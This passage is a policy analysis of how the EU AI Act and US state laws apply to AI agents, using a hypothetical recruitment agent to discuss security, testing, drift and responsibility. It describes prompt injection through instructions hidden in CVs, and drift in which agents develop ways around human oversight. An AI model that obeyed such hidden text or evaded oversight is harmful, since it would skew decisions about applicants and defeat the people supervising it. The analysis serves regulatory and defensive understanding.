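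Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires restrictions at the interface to each tool, where the model cannot bypass them. An agent that only summarises mail would receive a connection that can read messages but has no function for sending or deleting them. They do not regard a line in the agent's instructions telling it never to delete mail or forward it to outsiders as a security control, because the model may fail to follow that line after reading a hidden instruction. The agent should also have no more access than the person who gave it the task, and the provider should restrict open-ended abilities such as running any code the model writes.

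A stricter version gives the agent a password or key only for the action it is about to perform and withdraws it afterwards. The recruitment agent could send mail only after the manager had approved the five invitations, and only to those five addresses.

Such limits do not prevent every attack. A survey that Nannini and colleagues cite found that current defences don't stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately have. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that makes the recruitment agent rank them first, which requires no extra permission. The Spanish authority's guidance therefore includes the rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent combines all three, because it reads strangers' CVs, holds their personal data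 and decides who receives an invitation. It would therefore need a human approval point even if its permissions were perfectly set.

Some providers will have a second way to meet Article 15's security requirement. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions counts as complying. But the general standards for that law deal with conventional weaknesses such as poor encryption, and Nannini and colleagues note that they do not cover hidden instructions or the misuse of one tool through another. A provider that relied on those standards alone could have a system that is secure against conventional attacks but still follows instructions hidden in a CV.

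### How much testing is enough

Reading forty applications, ranking them, writing five invitations and making the calendar entries takes the recruitment agent about fifty steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, if errors are independent, and if the agent never repairs one, the chance that a task of n steps succeeds is

success rate = r^n

With a reliability of 99% per step, this gives 0.99^50, or about 61%. The table shows how quickly small differences add up.

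| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% |

Neither assumption is quite true of real agents. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 99.5% per step and it completes 78% of the fifty-step tasks. Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose they occur only in the 10% of runs where the CVs have an unusual layout, and one step in ten fails in those runs. The average reliability is still 99% per step, but about 90% of all runs succeed. A per-step figure is therefore a poor guide to performance on whole tasks, so the company has to test the agent on complete runs.

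Showing that serious failures are rare takes a lot of runs. Take a failure that is easy to recognise, such as sending one applicant's details to another. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the company needs enough runs without a failure that an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

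To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is below about 3%. If one failure occurs, the company needs around 4,740 runs in total to support the same claim.

An agent that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

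The computing cost is manageable. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 for its long hacking attempts, and at that rate 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000. Checking the results could cost more. If a person needs ten minutes for each run, the work takes 500 hours, or about three months for one full-time employee. The runs also have to differ from one another. A company that uses twenty vacancies 150 times each learns a lot about those vacancies but does not have 3,000 independent results.

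The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the company wants the same assurance for each combination of four languages and three types of job, it needs twelve sets of 3,000 runs, or 36,000 in total. These runs would still not cover deliberate attacks, because an applicant who hides instructions in a CV looks for the one wording that works. Testers can hire people to attack the agent, but if those people fail to break it, testers still cannot calculate how often real attacks would succeed.

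Neither the AI Act nor the draft standard on risk management prescribes 1 in 1,000 or any other failure rate. A smaller test may be adequate when a person checks every message before it goes out. But a few hundred runs are too few to support a provider's claim of a very low failure rate.

### The unfinished standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into methods that a company can follow. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them together and are behind schedule. According to the Council of the EU, the original deadline was April 2025 and the revised one was August 2026. By early December 2026, only the standard on quality management appears to have reached the Official Journal.

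| Standard | Subject | Status | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July 2026, in the Official Journal since October | Provider identifies the requirements for each system and monitors it after sale |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | Provider considers the system's autonomy and its interaction with other AI systems |
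| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Still an undated draft in May 2026 | Scope includes autonomous systems that work in several steps |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Working draft in early 2026, no sign of publication since | Refers to separate methods for evaluating language software |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | Gives an email agent with read-only access as an example and treats open-ended code execution as a risk |

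Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date EN 18286, the quality management standard, takes legal effect. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. After publication, the European Commission reviews the content of each standard before citing it. The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to citation. If the cybersecurity standard were published on schedule and took as long, it would be cited in April 2027, eight months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

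To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft standard that passes its public enquiry can skip the final formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. An objection that a draft overlooks chains of cooperating agents may therefore have no effect until the second edition.

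EN 18286, the first standard, gives a company a recognised way to organise its work, and a company that follows it can presume that its quality system complies with Article 17. Following the standard doesn't establish whether a particular agent is accurate, secure or easy to stop. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

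The drafts for those requirements also leave many decisions to the provider. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the accuracy standard likewise offers metrics and methods but no threshold for sufficient accuracy. The lack of fixed limits is understandable, since one threshold could hardly suit both a recruitment agent and a clinical agent. But two companies could follow the same standard, choose very different limits and both declare that their agents comply.

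Nannini and colleagues examined the January 2026 drafts and found that none had a separate category for agents. The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Its report came before the current drafts, and the email example in the cybersecurity standard suggests that the drafters have since paid some attention to the problem. A draft international guide on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is still written for systems that present separate outputs to a human reviewer. It therefore suits a program that scores CVs much better than an agent that sends interview invitations before anyone has reviewed them.

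A company can assess its own recruitment agent even if standards are missing. It can argue directly from the text of Articles 9 to 15 that the agent complies, but it gets no presumption of compliance. Providers of biometric systems, however, can't self-assess until the necessary standards are available.

### Whether self-assessment is good enough for agents

There are three main arguments for letting providers assess their own agents. Outside assessment costs money, which is a bigger burden for a company with twenty employees than for Google. It also takes time, and providers change their agents often, so having a notified body assess every important change would delay updates, including security fixes. Finally, the provider knows its tools, permissions and customers better than any outsider.

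The argument about time is the most convincing for agents. The cost argument is weaker, because most of the expense of a serious assessment comes from the tests, which a responsible provider has to pay for under either system. A notified body's fee is extra, but it would have to be very high to be unreasonable for a product that could screen hundreds of thousands of applicants.

The builder knows the scaffold, but another company usually made the model, so the argument about expertise is only half right. Model providers must give builders a "good understanding" of a model's abilities and limits, yet Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty so vague that a few general warnings might satisfy it. Notified bodies would have the same difficulty, and they would also lack proven methods. According to Nannini and colleagues, there are hardly any validated tests for the behaviour of agents, especially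 several agents working together. Without good tests, an assessor's certificate could make customers more confident than they should be.

Self-assessment also creates a conflict of interest, and the discretion in the requirements makes that conflict worse for agents than for simpler software. The company that wants to sell the recruitment agent chooses the accuracy measure, the acceptable level of risk, the test conditions and the number of runs, and decides whether the agent has passed. Even if it makes these choices in good faith, it can end up testing the agent mostly on CVs the agent handles well.

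Public information does little to correct this. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents, as finding that fewer than 20% of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations. Some developers probably do more than they publish, and most of these products are not high-risk under the Act. But customers comparing two agents usually have only the sellers' own descriptions. Registration will help somewhat, because the EU database will show that a provider has declared its agent compliant, but applicants and employers will not learn from the declaration how many runs the company tested or what it counted as a failure.

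Self-assessment is reasonable for requirements that an authority can easily check later. An inspector can see within minutes whether the agent's mail connection has a delete function, whether the log records tool results and whether the approval point works. Self-assessment is much less reasonable for accuracy and robustness, because the outcome depends on which tests the provider chose, and an inspector would have to redo the testing to find out what it missed.

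Article 43(6) of the Act already allows these requirements to be treated differently. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure "or parts thereof" to the other areas of Annex III, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For recruitment agents, it could require an outside assessor to review the test plan and rerun a sample of the tests, while the provider continued to check permissions and logs itself. This would cost less than a full assessment and cover the part where the provider's judgement is least reliable. However, few assessors are likely to be ready for agents, so the Commission could hardly introduce even this limited check by December 2027.

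## Changes after assessment and who answers for them

A conformity assessment covers an agent as it was when the provider tested it. A year later, the recruitment agent may have an extra tool, new instructions, a newer model and several hundred notes about past vacancies. Somebody then has to decide whether the old assessment is still good enough. If a customer or a supplier made the changes, it may also be unclear who is responsible for the agent.

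### The test for a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on sale or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment, even if the same customer continues to use it (Article 43(4)).

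Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. These changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that they must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The exemption mentions only learning systems, but the definition of a substantial modification already excludes any change the provider planned, so adding a planned new tool or model is not a substantial modification either.

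The concept comes from EU product law, which the European Commission explains in a non-binding manual called the Blue Guide. As Nannini and colleagues summarise its test for software, a change makes a product new only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
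3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide and the Act can lead to different results. Suppose the provider extends the recruitment agent from outside applicants to employees who want a promotion, and good tests show no extra risk. The change does not meet the Blue Guide's second condition, but under the Act an unplanned change of purpose is enough. Nannini and colleagues also doubt that the third condition fits an agent whose behaviour shifts while the same copy keeps running. Article 43(4) largely removes that doubt for high-risk systems, because it requires a new assessment whether or not anyone distributes the system again.

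According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide allows a manufacturer to reuse tests and documents in a new assessment for any aspect that the change does not affect, and it treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A provider that adds a tool to its agent might therefore have to repeat its security tests but not its tests of how the agent reads qualifications.

### Five changes to the recruitment agent

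"Affected" in the Act's definition is vague, because almost any update changes an agent's results a little. The table gives a plausible reading for five kinds of change. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the scaffold sends to the model.

| Change | Probably routine | Probably substantial, unless the provider planned and assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A second calendar service with the same functions | Web search that lets the agent look up applicants |
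| New system prompt | A friendlier tone in invitations | An instruction to prefer applicants without gaps in employment |
| Model updated by its supplier | A version that performs the same in the provider's tests | A version that ranks people differently or makes more errors |
| Memory built up over months | Notes on which meeting rooms interviewers like | Notes on which applicants managers chose |
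| Learning from use | Monthly retraining within tested limits | Retraining without limits or checks for bias |

Web search exposes the agent to personal information that the provider never tested it on, and to web pages where attackers can hide instructions. The new prompt is only one sentence long, but it would make the agent rank many women who have taken parental leave lower. Neither change involves training, so neither would count toward the one-third compute test for companies that modify models.

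Customers can make some of these changes themselves. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Schnurr does not resolve this case, but a provider that offers a setting can foresee that customers will use it, and should have tested its full range. Likewise, if a manager can switch off approval for rejection letters, the provider's assessment has to cover an agent that sends them without approval.

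Agent builders have the least control over updates to the model. A supplier may withdraw an old version, or put a new one behind the same name without any action by the builder. The builder can reduce the problem by asking for a fixed version and testing its successor before switching, but a quick test can miss rare errors. If the new model makes a serious error in 1 of 200 runs, five times as often as the old one, a builder that runs it 300 times has a 22% chance of seeing no serious errors.

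The agent's memory can change its ranking even if nobody updates the system. If the agent notes each person a manager picks, and managers tend to pick people from two local colleges, it may start to rank everyone else lower. Retraining on managers' choices can have the same effect. Article 15 therefore requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later operation.

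Small changes can also add up. Suppose the provider lets each monthly update widen the gap between men's and women's selection rates by up to half a percentage point. Every update could pass, and after a year the gap could be 6 points wider. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. CERRE's project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, but the concern is reasonable. A provider can catch most of this gradual change with little effort by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with last month's.

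### Planning changes in advance

Because planned changes are exempt, providers have a reason to plan for as many as they can. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice. At the extreme, a provider could write "the underlying model may change" in its technical file and argue that it had foreseen every later model. That sentence should not be enough to exempt those models, because nobody would have assessed what they do.

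US medical device law has a more developed version of the idea. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should include a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

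A plan on this pattern for moving the recruitment agent to a newer model might look like this (the limits are only examples):

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | A newer version of the same supplier's model, with the same tools and permissions |
| Test | 3,000 complete runs, spread over every language and type of job for which the provider sells the agent |
| Limits | Wrong facts from at most 1% of CVs, no applicant's details sent to another, and a gap between men's and women's selection rates no more than 2 points wider than in the first assessment |
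| Main risk | The new model may be more likely to follow instructions hidden in CVs, so testers repeat their attacks |
| If the new version fails | Customers stay on the old one |

An inspector could check such a plan against the test results to see whether the provider had kept to it. Its wording is also too narrow to justify adding web search.

The FDA reviews a device's change plan before the device goes on sale, but the provider of a recruitment agent would write and approve its own plan and decide whether each update had passed. Oversight of a European clinical agent is closer to the FDA's approach, because a notified body usually examines the agent's technical file. In Schnurr's hospital example, a declared plan covers recalibrating a program that scores surgical risk, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

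Such plans work well when somebody decides to make a change and can test it first. They help less when an agent changes gradually during use, although a plan can still limit what the agent may store in memory.

### Behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts after deployment, without a deliberate new release. Nannini and colleagues separate it from two more manageable kinds of change:

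- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing among documented tools, using information from the current session and looking up documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it and covered it in the conformity assessment.
- **Continued learning** means that the agent's model or decision rules change through use, for example because the provider fine-tunes the model on conversations with users. It may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
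- **Emergent drift** occurs when an agent finds uses for its tools that the provider never anticipated, accumulates memory that shifts its behaviour, goes beyond its documented tasks or develops ways around human oversight.

The recruitment agent's memory could belong to the first class or the third. The effects of notes about meeting rooms are easy to anticipate and test. It is much harder to predict the effects of notes about managers' favourite applicants, although a provider that had tested those effects and set limits could still call them anticipated.

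An agent's results can also get worse without anyone modifying the agent, for example once applicants write their CVs to suit it. The provider must still notice the decline and deal with it under its risk management and monitoring duties.

Little is known about how fast agents drift in practice. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows in which several agents worked together on business automation, financial analysis or compliance checks. It measured drift with an "Agent Stability Index", on which 1 meant perfect stability. The index combined twelve measures, including whether similar inputs led to similar answers, which tools the agents used, how often they agreed and how often a person had to step in. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as the baseline.

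In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline got faster as the workflows went on. Agents succeeded at 87% of tasks in stable workflows and 51% in those that had drifted. Giving agents examples of their own early behaviour reduced drift by 70%. Combining this with regular summaries of their memory and a router that avoided unstable agents reduced it by 82% but used 23% more computation.

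These numbers are weak evidence about real agents, because Rath did not run any and the results depend on the simulation's assumptions. They are also partly circular, since the index includes the rate of human intervention and Rath then reports that workflows with a low index needed more of it. The paper gives the cut-off for drift as 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85 in different places. Nannini and colleagues cite the study as empirical evidence that drift is measurable, which is more than it can support. The study still offers a useful list of things to monitor and a plausible reason to test agents over hundreds of interactions, since an agent's earlier outputs become part of its later input and small habits can reinforce themselves.

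### Whether an agent with untraceable drift can meet the Act

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, allow effective oversight and perform accurately and robustly, and it requires providers to monitor them after release.
2. A provider can demonstrate this only if it can tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment.
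3. If the provider cannot reconstruct which tools, memory and rules the agent had at a given time, it cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation between runs.
4. The provider of such an agent therefore cannot show that it complies.

The first step is law, and the second is an inference that Article 12 strongly supports, because it requires a high-risk system's logs to help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. The same article requires a level of traceability "appropriate" to the system's purpose, so a provider does not have to explain every change in behaviour.

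The third step is an engineering judgement, and it goes a little too far. A provider with no record of the agent's old memory could still repeat the original tests and compare the results. It might find that the agent now ranks people differently but be unable to find out why. Detecting the change is enough to stop the agent and reassess it.

Nannini and colleagues were also too early in describing the requirements as "currently" binding in April 2026. The high-risk rules did not apply then and will not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027.

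They recommend that a provider wanting to be ready by then save a version of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals, continuously compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and write down how the company decides whether a change is substantial.

Suppose the provider ran the same forty applications 100 times during the first assessment, and one borderline applicant reached the top five in 50 of those runs. Six months later, with the agent's current memory, the same applicant reaches the top five in 65 of 100 runs. A difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed, so the provider should investigate. It can load the old memory into the current agent and repeat the test. If the result returns to about 50, the memory is probably the cause.

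With 20 runs each time, the equivalent results would be 10 and 13, and the provider could not distinguish that difference from chance. A provider that checks dozens of applicants this way will also find a few large differences by chance, so it should choose its measures beforehand.

This method has two weaknesses. A fixed set of applications will not show that the agent has found a new use for its email tool, so the provider also needs logs and narrow permissions. After the supplier withdraws the old model, the provider can no longer repeat an old run exactly.

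For many products, a simpler answer is to give the agent fewer ways to drift. A recruitment agent with a fixed model version, a short list of tools and a memory that starts empty for each vacancy has little opportunity to change over the months. Managers will have to repeat their preferences, but that inconvenience seems acceptable for a system that decides who gets an interview. The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues holds for a provider that lets memory grow unchecked, keeps no versions and never repeats its tests, but providers can avoid that situation.

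### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a customer, distributor or other third party takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** A recruitment agency puts its own name on the agent. A contract can allocate the duties differently, for example by leaving them with the original company.
- **Substantial modification.** In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to assess its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos.
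- **Change of purpose.** A company takes a general assistant that is not high-risk and builds a tool on it that ranks CVs. The assistant itself may stay technically the same.

The provision covers any "other third-party". Read literally, it could make a model supplier the provider of a recruitment agent that its update substantially changed, and of every other high-risk agent on the same model. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, since the article deals with suppliers separately in paragraph 4. The company that sells the agent should remain responsible for it.

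Changes of purpose are the hardest to recognise. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. The personnel department still ranks applicants by hand but uses the assistant to summarise CVs, and some employees ask it to compare skills and experience systematically. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems.

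The small firm whose manager asked the office agent to rank forty applicants has gone further than that, because Annex III lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use. One request might not be enough to "modify the intended purpose", a phrase that suggests something more lasting. If the manager does it for every vacancy, the firm has in effect given the agent a new purpose. An agent could also start screening applications on its own, if the manager told it only to "sort out the staffing problem". As Schnurr points out, Article 25(1)(c) does not suit this last case, because nobody deliberately chose a high-risk use.

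Once a new provider takes over, the original one no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it has to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original provider must, where relevant:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
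- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The wording fits only systems that were not high-risk before, so a company that sells a recruitment agent, which is already high-risk, cannot use the exception against a customer that rebrands or modifies it.

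The exception works badly for the office agent. The provider's written exclusion of hiring keeps the agent out of the high-risk class, and it probably also means the provider doesn't have to help a firm that ignores the exclusion. The firm would then need a quality management system, a technical file and thousands of test runs for software it cannot look inside. Its only realistic option is to stop using the agent to rank applicants. This makes some sense as a deterrent, but it protects applicants only if the firm knows about the rule.

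The original provider may not know about a modification either. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to report one to the company that made the system, and a provider with thousands of customers cannot watch what each of them does. Excluding high-risk uses also may not free the original provider of all duties. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of models, tools and other components to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and access that provider needs. The paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, so the office agent's provider might still owe help to a company that built the agent into a recruitment product.

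The Commission is supposed to settle such questions. *Article 96* of the Act requires it to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, and the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (2025) lists both as planned. In its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification, the Commission wrote that it was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines. There was no sign of either document by early December. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November reports a consultation on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments, but nothing on these two subjects.

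### Monitoring and incident reports after release

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission also plans an optional template for this monitoring. Customers must monitor the agent according to its instructions for use and tell the provider about serious incidents.

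The provider of a recruitment agent depends heavily on its customers' data to detect bias. Suppose twenty women and twenty men with similar qualifications apply for a job, and the agent picks four men and one woman. Picking five applicants at random would give at most one woman about 17% of the time, so the employer has little reason to suspect bias. If the agent did the same for 100 such vacancies, it would have picked 100 women out of 500 people instead of about 250, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Only the provider is likely to see enough vacancies to notice the pattern, and it can do so only if employers record applicants' sex and share their results.

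Discrimination of this kind can be a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The other categories are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The initial report may be incomplete.

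The provider then has to investigate, and before informing the authority it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is difficult with an agent that has memory, because the agent adds notes as it works, and clearing its memory to stop the harm may destroy evidence. The provider can solve most of this problem by first saving a copy of the agent's memory and settings.

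Finding the cause is much harder when several companies contributed to the result. Suppose the recruitment agent starts to reject qualified nurses in March. In February, the model's supplier released a minor update, the agent's provider switched to a new PDF reader, an online job board rearranged the data it sends, and a hospital manager added the instruction "prefer recent experience". Each change may have been harmless alone. To test every combination, an investigator would need 16 versions of the agent (2^4), or 1,600 runs at 100 per version. Eight of those versions need the old model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

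Schnurr's hospital example has the same difficulty. One vendor's program scores surgical risk, and another vendor's program uses that score to set its alarms when monitoring patients after operations. When the first vendor recalibrates its program, the second program can start to miss patients who are getting worse, although its own vendor has changed nothing. There may have been no substantial modification to either system.

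Lawyers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately address it, and that occasional checks leave regulators without the means to oversee agents and intervene in time. Even for incidents at the largest AI companies, authorities have had to ask for basic facts. According to a news report that Uuk summarises, the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic include how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU.

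The Act does give the regulator someone to approach, because the provider of the high-risk agent must report an incident and correct the system even if the fault lies in another company's model. The provider needs its suppliers' help to do this properly, but Schnurr notes that the Act barely addresses how companies in the supply chain should tell one another about changes.

The written agreements under Article 25(4) could fill part of the gap by requiring suppliers to announce updates in advance, keep old versions available for six months and label their logs so that investigators can match them with the agent's. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools and other components, and it could include these requirements. A company with twenty employees is unlikely to negotiate such terms with a large model supplier.

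## Classifying by developer, autonomy or permitted actions

Rules based on training compute or intended use do not cover the network-operations agent, even though it can stop every till in a chain of furniture shops. Lawmakers could instead classify an agent by the company that develops it, by how independently it works, or by the actions its permissions allow. Three US states already use a version of developer-based classification. Classification by autonomy or permitted actions appears mainly in research proposals and in voluntary guidance such as Singapore's.

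### Large developers in three US states

California, New York and Illinois impose their fullest duties only on a "large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California includes the revenue of affiliated companies. Companies already calculate their revenue for their accounts, so the revenue test costs almost nothing to apply.

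Lawmakers reached the $500 million revenue threshold in stages. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". New York's original RAISE Act used spending instead of revenue. According to an article on JD Supra, it treated a company as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. It also expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

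The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act covers the same models as California's law. New York thereby lost two useful features, a spending test that could reach a company that bought a lot of compute before it earned anything and a distillation rule that could reach small but capable models.

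In California, the text of SB 53 on AGORA gives a large frontier developer four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models against theft. The company reviews it every year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.
- With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
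- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance with the framework.

A "catastrophic" risk is a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A coding agent that deletes one company's database falls far short of this definition.

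Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They publish a shorter report on each model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it. The maximum for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is less than the average hourly revenue of a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

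Illinois's law, signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. A developer could pass the audit by following its own framework, even if nobody had tested the agents that other companies build on its models.

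### When a small company builds the agent

Suppose a company with twenty employees builds the coding agent on a large frontier developer's model. The company does not train a model itself, so it has no duties under any of the three laws.

The model's developer has duties under SB 53, because the law counts making a model available for "combination with other software" as deploying it. The developer's transparency report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. If one restriction is that the model should not control live systems unattended, the law does not oblige the agent's builder to comply, and only the builder's contract with the developer might.

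Incident reports have a similar weakness, because the developer may know little about what the agent did. If an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the New York governor's signing memo for the RAISE Act allows the developer's report to describe the limits of its knowledge, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If a fault in the builder's scaffold repeated one harmless command ten thousand times, the developer could argue that the scaffold caused the damage, and the builder would still have no duties.

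The state laws apply to the coding agent only through its model, and only if that model took more than 10^26 operations to train. They do not cover the CV-screening agent or the network-operations agent, because both run on 8-billion-parameter models whose training compute is far below the threshold. This would be the case even if Google had built the two agents, since the laws' main duties concern frontier models, not everything a large developer sells.

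A large company would find it hard to avoid the revenue test. In California, moving its AI work into a subsidiary does not help, because affiliates' revenue counts too. But a well-funded newcomer can use investors' money to train a model above 10^26 operations while its revenue is still below the threshold. If its revenue first passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028.

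### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that characteristics of the company should trigger regulation, for example its total spending on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how a company protects its models, what it does with them before release, and who inside can overrule a launch. A rule about individual models is an awkward way to address these matters. Bank supervisors similarly examine a whole bank without waiting for a single loan to cross a threshold.

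The state laws are only partly entity-based, because they combine a test for the company with a test for the model. A purely entity-based law would cover the 2026 Claude models that fell below 10^26 operations, because Anthropic could not leave the category by training more efficiently. It could also cover agents that a developer uses only internally.

The main objection to classifying by developer is that small firms also build capable agents. But nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so supervising the three companies that develop those models would cover the model inside most products. That would help with dangers the model's developer can reduce, such as assistance with cyberattacks, but not with builders who give an agent too much access or firms that download an open model.

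Small firms also catch up. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and compute prices stay the same, a training run that costs $360 million today would cost $10 million in two years. Entity-based rules therefore work best as an early warning, because they cover a new capability when it first appears but become less effective once other companies can afford it.

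Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would apply directly to internal research agents, which the EU's scientific research exemption may cover.

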